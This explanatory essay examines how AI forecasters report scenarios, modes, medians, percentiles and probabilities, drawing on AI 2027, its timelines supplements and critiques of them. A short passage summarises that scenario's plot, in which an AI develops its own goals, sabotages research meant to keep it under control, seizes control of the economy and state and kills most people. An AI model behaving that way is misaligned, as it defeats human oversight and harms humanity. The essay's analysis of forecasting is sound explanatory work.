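# How AI forecasters report scenarios, medians, percentiles and probabilities

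## What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a detailed, internally consistent story about the future that its authors offer as a prediction. Several writers have produced scenario forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). The form suits AI because arguments about it tend to stay abstract. An author who has to describe what happens each month soon finds the steps that nobody has thought through, and critics get specific claims to dispute.

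A story has to give one date for each event, but the forecasters who write it usually think a wide range of dates is possible. They tend to put that range in a footnote or a supplement, which readers reach after the story, if at all.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which an AI system that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published online with the story, gives later dates for the same event. Eli Lifland gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2030, Nikola Jurkovic by 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, taken together, by 2033. These dates are consistent with the story, because someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think a later date is more likely than not. But a reader who has seen only the title can't know that these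 forecasters thought the event would more likely than not come after 2027.

Careful readers also turn probabilities into flat predictions. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Twelve days later, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) quoted that range correctly and then restated it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The range extends on both sides of 50%, and the forecasters use "superintelligence" for a later milestone.

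### Four kinds of text that look alike

A dated story about AI can be a prediction, an illustration of one possibility, a warning about a bad case, or a recommendation. Any of these can have months for headings and invented companies for characters, so the format doesn't show which kind it is. The kinds differ in what would count against them. Events that go differently count against a prediction, but an illustration fails only if the events could not happen or if nobody learns anything by thinking about them. A warning can be good even if the disaster never comes, provided it was likely enough to justify preparing. The merit of a recommendation depends on whether the plan would work and whether anyone had a better one.

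Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as a prediction. They wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and added that the text was "not a recommendation or exhortation". *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, is an illustration. CFG chose five scenarios, from a slump in AI to runaway progress, as varied starting points for policymakers who want to stress-test their plans. The nearest example of a warning is also *AI 2027*, as its co-author Scott Alexander presented it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He described a fast scenario that was "not our precise median, but also not something we feel safe ruling out". AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, described a delay of superintelligence to 2040 in *AI 2040*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction".

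Labels like these do not always reach the reader. Axios' *First look* (2026) announced *AI 2040* under a headline about a "new warning", though the article described a prescription. Specialists have the same trouble. In an online discussion of AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach given abilities), Kokotajlo posted a scenario with dated stages, and a later commenter could not tell whether to read them as "mainline predictions or a 25th percentile bullish scenario". Kokotajlo replied that it was "NOT my median prediction" but a thought experiment, meant to draw out what evidence would change other people's minds.

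How much a wrong date matters also depends on whether a scenario is a warning or a prediction. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a reader took the project as a warning and objected that, by the authors' own later medians, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". If *AI 2027* is a warning, a quiet 2027 would discredit it just as the danger approached. If it is a prediction, it would simply have missed its date. Its authors could correctly reply that they had put most of their probability on later years, but in 2028 it would be hard to persuade people who remembered the title.

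### The spread of dates behind a story

A *distribution* is the full set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible dates. Kokotajlo once gave a year-by-year distribution for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and a commenter in the same discussion copied it out. The running totals and the last row are calculated from those figures.

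| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% | 15% |
| 2025 | 15% | 30% |
| 2026 | 15% | 45% |
| 2027 | 10% | 55% |
| 2028 | 5% | 60% |
| 2029 | 5% | 65% |
| 2030 | 3% | 68% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 2% a year | 78% |
| After 2035, or never | 22% | 100% |

The *mode* is the most likely value. Here 2024, 2025 and 2026 tie for it at 15% each, so a story set in any one of those years had an 85% chance of getting the year wrong. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2026 and 55% by the end of 2027, so the median is around the middle of 2027, even though 2027 itself is less likely than any of the three years before it.

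A *percentile* works like the median but uses a different share of the probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the event has happened. In the table, that is about two thirds of the way through 2024. The table doesn't give a date for the 90th percentile, because the running total reaches only 78% by the end of 2035, the last dated row. An *80% interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Kokotajlo's therefore starts in 2024 and ends at an unknown date after 2035, or has no end if more than 10% of the probability is on "never". Lifland and Jurkovic dealt with long tails by writing the upper end of some intervals as ">2050".

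A scenario's percentile depends on whether the possible futures are ranked by speed or by date. Alexander called *AI 2027* an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the possible futures go more slowly. If they are ranked by date, from earliest to latest, the same scenario is near the 20th percentile.

These probabilities can change just because time passes. When the commenter asked for an update, Kokotajlo cut 2024 from 15% to 5%, left the other years roughly unchanged and suggested rescaling them so that the total stayed at 100%, which means multiplying every later row by 95/85. The cumulative probability at the end of 2027 is then 49.7%, so the median moves from the middle of 2027 to the first weeks of 2028. The mode becomes a tie between 2025 and 2026.

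AI timelines are usually lopsided, with much of the probability in the next few years and a long tail after that. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 for the full automation of coding, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. In such a distribution the mode normally comes before the median, so comparing one forecast's mode with another's median doesn't show how far a view has moved. Newspapers made this comparison in early 2026, and the forecasters complained about it in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

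### AI 2027 and its supporting forecasts

Five people signed *AI 2027*, which appeared on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, worked on it full time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

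The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that gets steadily better at writing code and has nearly automated the job by early 2027. China steals the model. OpenBrain's systems then take over AI research, each generation speeding up work on the next, and within about a year they far exceed human ability. They have also acquired goals of their own, and staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

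The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI, which gains effective control of the economy and the state and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, but it has two endings. Lifland gave several reasons for this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He and his co-authors wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it rather than to disaster. They tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic. Lifland considered that a finding in itself. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain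 than they were.

Supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates research), AI goals and security support the story. Dean's compute numbers came early and went into the story more or less directly. For the AI's goals, the authors listed hypotheses and wrote the most likely one into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the story is not the output of the timelines model. Lifland described these two forecasts as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

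Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the story as a whole to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as the rough timing, whether the AI turns against its makers and how far the government gets involved, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. They claimed less for the particulars. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

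*AI 2027* also does not simply follow the most likely event at every step. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picks the more likely branch will never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, so the scenario will have too few surprises. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had this flaw, but he admitted that any particular surprise would have given critics an easy target.

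### The milestones

A forecast date means little unless the event is defined. Several milestones recur in this group's work, and most concern AI research because the group expects automating that research to speed up everything that follows.

A *superhuman coder* is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In Lifland and Jurkovic's more precise definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition does not require the system to decide which experiments are worth running.

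An *automated coder* can replace a company's whole coding staff. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) framed this as a choice in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland called the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so a date forecast for one does not exactly apply to the other.

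A *superhuman AI researcher* handles the judgement in AI research as well as the coding. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work, and the group calls this AGI in its recent charts. *Superintelligence* is a later milestone, when AI is much better than the best human at every kind of intellectual work.

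Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, compare the scenario's dates with their own estimates. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimate when the later milestones would follow. Their median for the superhuman AI researcher is July 2027, a month earlier than in the scenario. For superintelligence, which the scenario dates to December 2027, their median is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They therefore give less than even odds that superintelligence arrives by the scenario's date, even if the superhuman coder arrives on schedule.

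These dates are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. The group later admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and that some members' assumptions had differed from what the documentation implied. Since August 2026 its forecasts have described a world in which progress is as fast as technically feasible. In the *Q3.5* update in November, every author thought a superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially.

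Anyone who publishes a forecast like this has to decide whether to accompany the story with the most likely year, the median or a range, and to establish whose number it is and whether it came from a model or from someone's overall judgement. They also have to judge how probable such a detailed story can be and, if there are several stories, whether to give each a probability. Before settling on a title, a summary and a chart, the forecaster needs some idea of how readers interpret words like "likely", ranges and vivid narrative. After publication, the forecaster has to report any changes of mind in a way that lets readers compare the old and new forecasts on the same terms, and eventually check the forecast against what happened.

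## Choosing between the most likely year, the median and a range

People who follow AI often say they have a two-year AGI timeline, but rarely say what the two years measure. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Lewis (2026) settles on two possible meanings. One is the mean of only those futures in which AGI arrives, and the other is the median or another percentile, occasionally the 90th. Lewis first took the phrase to mean the mean of the speaker's whole distribution, but that mean is infinite for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive. Scenario writers could also mean the mode, which is the most likely year.

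These readings imply very different medians. Suppose a speaker says "two years" and is as uncertain as the forecaster in the worked example below. Their median is 5.4 years if "two years" is their mode, 1.2 years if it is their mean, and less than seven months if it is their 90th percentile.

### Why the numbers differ

An event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today, but obstacles can delay it by decades, so forecasts of such events tend to have a long right tail. The *lognormal* is a convenient curve with this shape, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Its two parameters are the median wait and σ (sigma), which measures the spread in multiples instead of years. With σ = 1, the forecaster gives about a 68% chance that the true wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

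Take a forecaster with a median of 5 years and σ = 1. The other summaries follow from short formulas, where e is about 2.718:

- mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 1.8 years
- mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 8.2 years
- 10th percentile = median × e^(−1.28σ) = 1.4 years
- 90th percentile = median × e^(1.28σ) = 18 years

The same forecaster could honestly answer "about two years" (the mode), "five years" (the median) or "about eight years" (the mean), and would have an 80% interval from 1.4 to 18 years. The event has only a 16% chance of happening by the mode.

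The mode comes so early because it is the point where the probability per year is highest. This forecaster gives the same probability, about 26%, to the period from 2.5 to 5 years from now and the period from 5 to 10 years. The later period is twice as long, so an average year in it gets half as much. The most likely single year in this example is the second from now, but it has only a 12.6% chance, barely more than the third year's 12.5%.

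The mode can also mislead people who track it over time. If the forecaster becomes less certain and σ rises to 1.5 while the median stays at 5 years, the mode drops from 1.8 years to about six months. Someone who follows only the most likely date would conclude that the forecaster now expects the event much sooner, when the forecaster has only become less certain.

### When the event may never happen

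Now suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the event never happens and keeps the same curve for the other 80%.

| | Certain to happen eventually | 20% chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | 16% | 13% |
| 10th percentile | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Median | 5 years | 6.9 years |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 76% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 18 years | none |
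| Mean | 8.2 years | none |

The median moves because the event now happens in only 80 of 100 possible futures. The median is now the time by which the event has happened in 50 of the 100, or 62.5% of those 80, which is 6.9 years. There is no 90th percentile, because the cumulative probability never exceeds 80%. Lewis notes in a footnote that the mean is "either infinite or undefined".

One fix is to average only the futures in which the event happens. This gives 8.2 years again, but it would also give 8.2 years if the chance of never were 80%, so it leaves out the chance of never, which most readers would want to know. The median does respond to changes in that chance. It fails only when the chance of never reaches 50%, and then the forecaster can say that the event is more likely to never happen than to happen.

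The most likely single year now has a probability of about 10%, half that of "never", so "never" is the mode. A forecaster asked for the single most likely outcome could truthfully answer "never" while thinking there is a 60% chance of arrival within ten years.

The simplest approach is to report the probability that AGI never arrives as a separate number and say whether the median includes it. A forecaster should also say what "never" covers, because AGI might be impossible, governments might ban it, or a catastrophe might come first. AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects governments to intervene has to account for that and should end up with a later median.

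Very late dates raise nearly the same problem as "never". In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on uncertainty about AI's arrival, one commenter calculated the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the group's forecasts for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's was 168 years, from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. The difference between 2165 and 2195 doesn't affect anyone's plans, so the upper ends are useful mainly for showing that both men leave about a 10% chance that superintelligence will come after everyone now alive is dead, or not at all. Stating that chance directly would be clearer.

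### Adding up the stages of a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. This is a natural way to write a story, but the periods can add up to a misleading total.

Suppose AI has to pass through three stages in a row, and the forecaster gives each stage a median of 1 year and σ = 1. Each stage's most likely length is 0.37 years. Adding the three most likely lengths gives 1.1 years, while adding the medians gives 3 years. To find the median of the total, the forecaster can draw a random length for each stage, add them up, and repeat this thousands of times. If the stages are independent, the median total is about 4 years.

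The difference arises because a stage can finish at most a year earlier than the forecaster allowed, but it can finish five or ten years later. Each stage has a 14% chance of taking more than three years, and the chance that at least one does is more than a third. There is about a one-in-three chance of completing all the stages within the 3-year total, and about a one-in-fifty chance of completing them within the 1.1-year total. The most likely total is a little over two and a half years, more than twice the sum of the most likely stage lengths.

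The mean lengths of the stages add up to the mean of the total, here 4.9 years. Medians add up this way only if the stages lengthen and shorten together, so that a slow first stage guarantees slow second and third ones. The stages of AI development are probably only partly linked. A shortage of computing power would slow every stage, whereas a theft or a new law might affect only one.

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* imagined an ordinary project whose listed steps add up to four months but whose best overall estimate is six. The extra two months allow for delays, some of which nobody can name in advance. The commenter thought the six-month estimate was better for planning around the project, and the four-month list was easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. That is a fair defence of a scenario without delays, provided the author also gives the longer estimate.

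A quantitative model can produce the same gap. The forecaster doesn't know the model's inputs exactly, so each input has a distribution. One way to get a date from such a model is to set every input to its median and run the model once. Another is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws random values for all the inputs, runs the model many times and takes the median of the resulting dates. AI Futures Project warns that the two methods can give significantly different dates. In the three-stage chain, a single run with median inputs gives 3 years and the simulations give about 4.

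The median of the simulations can also be earlier than the date from median inputs. Suppose AI could reach a milestone by either of two independent routes, each with a median of 5 years and σ = 1. A single run with median inputs gives 5 years, but the simulations count whichever route finishes first, and their median is 2.9 years. If a model only multiplies independent lognormal inputs, the two dates are the same. There is therefore no standard correction for a date from median inputs, and the forecaster has to run the simulations or at least say which kind of date it is. The difference is sometimes small. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a simple extrapolation of AI's skill at judging which research to pursue to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They got July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

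The differences are larger in *My AI Opinions*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecast the further wait for an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year, giving a 25% chance of less than 2 years, 50% of less than 10 and 75% of less than 50. Adding his two medians gives 2044, and if the two waits are independent, the median of the total is later than that. For readers who found this "too probabilistic", he also described his modal scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and the stronger AI in the late 2030s. Someone who read only that scenario and took its date for the stronger AI as Alexander's median would be at least five years too early.

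### Kokotajlo's distribution of January 2026

In January 2026 Kokotajlo published a distribution for when top-expert-dominating AI will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord used it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* to show how little readers learn from a single number. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is in 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

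The first half of Kokotajlo's distribution is close to the worked example, a lognormal with a median of 5 years and σ = 1 that starts in January 2026. The lognormal has its 10th percentile in May 2027 and gives 30% by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's distribution has a longer tail, with a 90th percentile later than the lognormal's, which is in early 2044.

Ord also divided the probability by American presidential term, which is a useful unit for anyone whose plans depend on who is in office.

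| Presidential term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The most likely year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. The average probability per year is about 9% in each term, but the next term is more likely because it has four years, while the current one had three left in January 2026. Unlike the median, the mode depends on how the forecaster divides up the calendar.

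Ord objects to the median because 2030 is an unremarkable point on this curve. He thought almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean something like three to five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Giving only the year also loses some information. AI Futures Project recorded this median as December 2030, nearly five years after January 2026. When the group collected its members' older forecasts, many of which named only a year, Lifland assumed each meant the middle of that year.

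Ord's preferred summary came from an imaginary conversation in which a policymaker concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", that it could come next year or six presidential terms from now, and that there is a one-in-five chance it falls outside even that range. Ord admitted that "no idea" understates how informative the distribution is. Kokotajlo put 63% of his probability on the seven years to January 2033, which is far from having no idea, and a government that heard only "no idea" might reasonably do nothing.

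Kokotajlo no longer holds this view, though the January figures are still a good example of a lopsided forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group gave a 35–65% probability that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

### Which way a percentile runs

Readers can interpret a percentile backwards even when the forecaster has chosen a suitable one. Alexander ranked futures by speed when he described an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten, but most published timelines rank them by date, so that a high percentile means a late date.

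In the worked example, the event arrives in 2.2 years in a scenario faster than 80% of futures, while the 80th percentile date is 11.6 years away. A reader who confuses the two is therefore off by more than nine years. Another reader may think Alexander gave the scenario an 80% chance, when the phrase implies about a 20% chance of going that fast or faster. Only the word "fast" prevents these mistakes, and it is easy to drop when repeating the phrase.

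It is also unclear whether "fast" means that AI arrives early or that it improves quickly after it arrives. *AI 2027* has an early date for the superhuman coder and then a rapid climb to superintelligence. Alexander mentioned that other members of the team had later medians and also expected automation to go more slowly. But AI could arrive early and then improve slowly, or arrive late and improve very quickly. One percentile can't describe both the arrival date and the speed of improvement, so forecasters have to name the milestone it refers to.

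A sentence that is hard to read backwards gives the probability, the event and the date, and then gives the remainder:

> We think there is about a 20% chance that a superhuman coder arrives by the end of March 2027, and about an 80% chance that it arrives later or never.

The equivalent for the scenario as a whole is "about a 20% chance that AI progress goes at least this fast". That figure covers only speed, and the chance that events follow the plot is much lower. Forecasters can rewrite any percentile in the same way. For example, a 10th percentile of 2027 becomes "a 10% chance by the end of 2027", if the forecaster meant the end of the year.

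"Conservative" is no clearer than "fast" as a description of a forecast, because people disagree about whether caution calls for a later or an earlier date. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter wanted AI 2027's team to show "a bit of timeline conservatism" by choosing a later year. Another replied that prudence could equally mean warning people about dangers that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the odds are below 50%.

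### Matching the number to its use

The mode is a defensible choice for dating the events of a story, because it lets the author describe events at the pace that seems most natural, without inventing a delay whose cause nobody can foresee. A co-author of *AI 2027*, replying to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who found this "a bit disingenous", said that using the mode seemed fine if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster was open about it. Kokotajlo's 2028 peak passes this test easily, at the 27th percentile. The mode in the worked example barely passes, at the 16th, and with σ = 1.5 it would fail, at the 7th. The test is a good one because it stops an author from using "most likely" for a date that the author thinks very unlikely to be met. Even a mode that passes is useful only for dating the story. A company that planned around the mode in the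 worked example would have an 84% chance of being ready too early.

The median is usually the best single number for comparing forecasts. It means the same thing for every forecaster, a few extreme dates in the tail do not move it, and expert surveys usually report it. AI Futures Project used AGI medians to reconstruct its members' views back to 2018, partly because it had more records of medians than of any other statistic.

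But where the curve is flat, a small change in probability moves the median a long way. In the worked example, raising the chance that the event never happens from 20% to 30% moves the median from 6.9 to 8.8 years. Medians also make a small disagreement look large when the two estimates fall on either side of 50%. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance "under 50%", but "not so far under". Lifland and colleagues would report a median in 2027 and Mowshowitz a later one, though their probabilities might differ by only ten or fifteen percentage points.

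Anyone making plans also needs a range. One participant in the *Broad Timelines* discussion proposed publishing the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and pointed out that American universities already use the 25th and 75th to report the test scores of the students they admit. In the worked example, the three percentiles are 2.5, 5 and 9.8 years. A five-number version adds the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are 1 year and 26 years in the example. The objection in the same thread was that three numbers would confuse most people more than two.

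Readers may also mistake the 25th-to-75th percentile range for the limits of what is possible, although the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the outcome will fall outside it. An 80% interval leaves out only 20% of the probability, so it is a better choice if the forecast has room for only one range. The forecaster should state how much probability the chosen range covers.

A range lets readers pick the end they like, which is a weakness. Ord expected many government ministers to do this. He compared them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A range is useful only to people who prepare for more than one part of it. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a plan for AI is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and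 has no fallback if they don't.

When a decision has a deadline, the most useful number is the probability that the event happens by then. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years from planning to having an effect. His median for transformative AI (AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress) is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The decision whether to write a book depends on his probability that such AI arrives within five years, rather than on the median or the interval. He puts that probability at about one in five, which leaves a four in five chance that the book appears in time.

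A probability by a fixed date also works when a forecaster thinks the event may come very late or never happen, and comparing such probabilities often shows that people disagree less than their medians suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Those are different milestones, but the dates still make the two men's views seem very far apart. Patel then gave their chances for a single event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's was around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

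The choice of date affects how large a disagreement looks. Two lognormal forecasts with σ = 1 and medians of 5 and 15 years give 30% and 5% for arrival within three years, but 99% and 89% for arrival within fifty. Reporting a probability for only one date can therefore make a dispute look wide or narrow. It is better to report probabilities for two or three dates that matter for decisions, such as the end of a presidential term or the year a new law takes effect.

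## Saying whose number it is and how it was produced

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic published eight medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, ranging from 2027 to 2033. A journalist could have called any of them "the forecast behind *AI 2027*". They differ partly because different people produced them, and partly because some are *model output* (the date a quantitative model gives) and others are *all-things-considered forecasts* (the forecaster's final view after allowing for what the model leaves out).

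| Median and 80% interval | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to >2050) | 2030 (2026 to >2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to >2050) | 2033 (2027 to >2050) |

The time-horizon model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability. It calls this length the AI's *time horizon*. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for whatever RE-Bench leaves out, such as handling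 very large codebases.

### The model's date and the forecaster's date

A model's output also reflects the judgment of whoever chose its inputs. All three dates in the benchmarks-and-gaps column come from the same method, but each forecaster supplied their own inputs. FutureSearch thought AI would need about 18 months of progress, at the 2024 pace, to learn to work without ready-made tests of its code. Lifland's estimate was 6 months and Jurkovic's was 3. Dan Schwarz, one of FutureSearch's forecasters, called this the biggest disagreement. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, developers may need about as long to produce training examples for it or to check an AI's answers.

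A reader can't tell how many people FutureSearch's 2033 median represents. Lifland and Jurkovic's results table puts the number of forecasters at three, but the estimates of the individual gaps came from two. Schwarz lists five people, including himself, who shared the overall view. Perhaps some of the five discussed the forecast without giving numbers.

Lifland's final median was later than the medians of both his models, which were August 2027 and December 2028. He gave some weight to the possibility that his modeling had a poor framework or omitted something important, and other ways of estimating the date pointed, on the whole, to a later one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he described this adjustment as an instinct to allow for unknown problems. He was glad he had followed it, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him than December 2028.

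FutureSearch also adjusted its date later, from January 2032 to November 2033, but forecasters don't always adjust in that direction. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the output of the group's new model, while his forecast for top-expert-dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's later stages were too slow because it left out automation of hardware research and the wider economy. So a reader who has only the model's output can't infer what the forecaster believes.

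Schwarz pointed out that the headline chart for *AI 2027* showed model output, which gave 2027 much more probability than the forecasters' final views did. He said the chart's forecast "assumes away certain concerns". Readers often most want the forecaster to have considered those concerns, so a report should give the final view first, then the model's date and the reason for the difference.

The *Q2.5* update is a good example of separating a model's output from the forecaster's own estimate. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He reported both sets, so readers who disagree with his adjustment can use the model's figures.

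### Whether the model earned its authority

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The model's dates depended heavily on the authors' guesses about the inputs and the shape of the curve, but titotal thought casual readers would see the simulations and graphs and assume the dates were rigorous extrapolations from data. Titotal had seen people base life decisions on those dates.

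Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that AI's time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In the simulations where it does, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. All the doublings together take no more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years. Titotal objected that it becomes infinite on the same date even if AI starts with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

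The same curve helps explain why the table's two time-horizon dates are both 2027, even though Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about what a superhuman coder would require. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, about 80 times the 1.5 months that Jurkovic thought would be enough. If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 3.7 years and Lifland's in 6.1. If the doublings get shorter, it would take 2.4 and 3.1 years. These figures leave out the model's other steps.

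In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and his co-authors said that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. This deals with the nanosecond example, but the 10% is still a judgement, and they admitted that they had spent little time comparing curves. They still defended faster-than-exponential growth, on the grounds that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon when measured against people. They now thought they should have given such growth a probability of more than 45%.

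Titotal also found a bug. With Lifland's median estimates, AI in the model speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway between those points, the code used a factor of 3.06, but Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87. Correcting this delayed the median by about nine months. This and other corrections, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

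Some of the problems were in the presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which reached the level of the best humans in 2026, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own ranges. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have made this clear. He and Kokotajlo also apologised for sharing a graph of rising time horizons that did not closely represent the model's output.

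The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, added notes about the errors and built a new model. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the original forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add it because he feared readers outside his circle would then think the forecast was useless.

Titotal was right about the presentation, because a date that moves by more than two years when critics check the code should not look like a measurement. But the authors also had a point when they wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about when AGI will arrive even if they refuse to put a number on it. Publishing the model also let a stranger find a nine-month error, which nobody could have found in an unexplained hunch. The errors affected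 Lifland's final view less than they affected the model, but his AGI median still moved from 2031 to 2033 between April and July 2025, partly because of the corrections.

"Our judgement, informed by a model" would have been an accurate description of these dates. "The model predicts" would not.

### What "the median expert" hides

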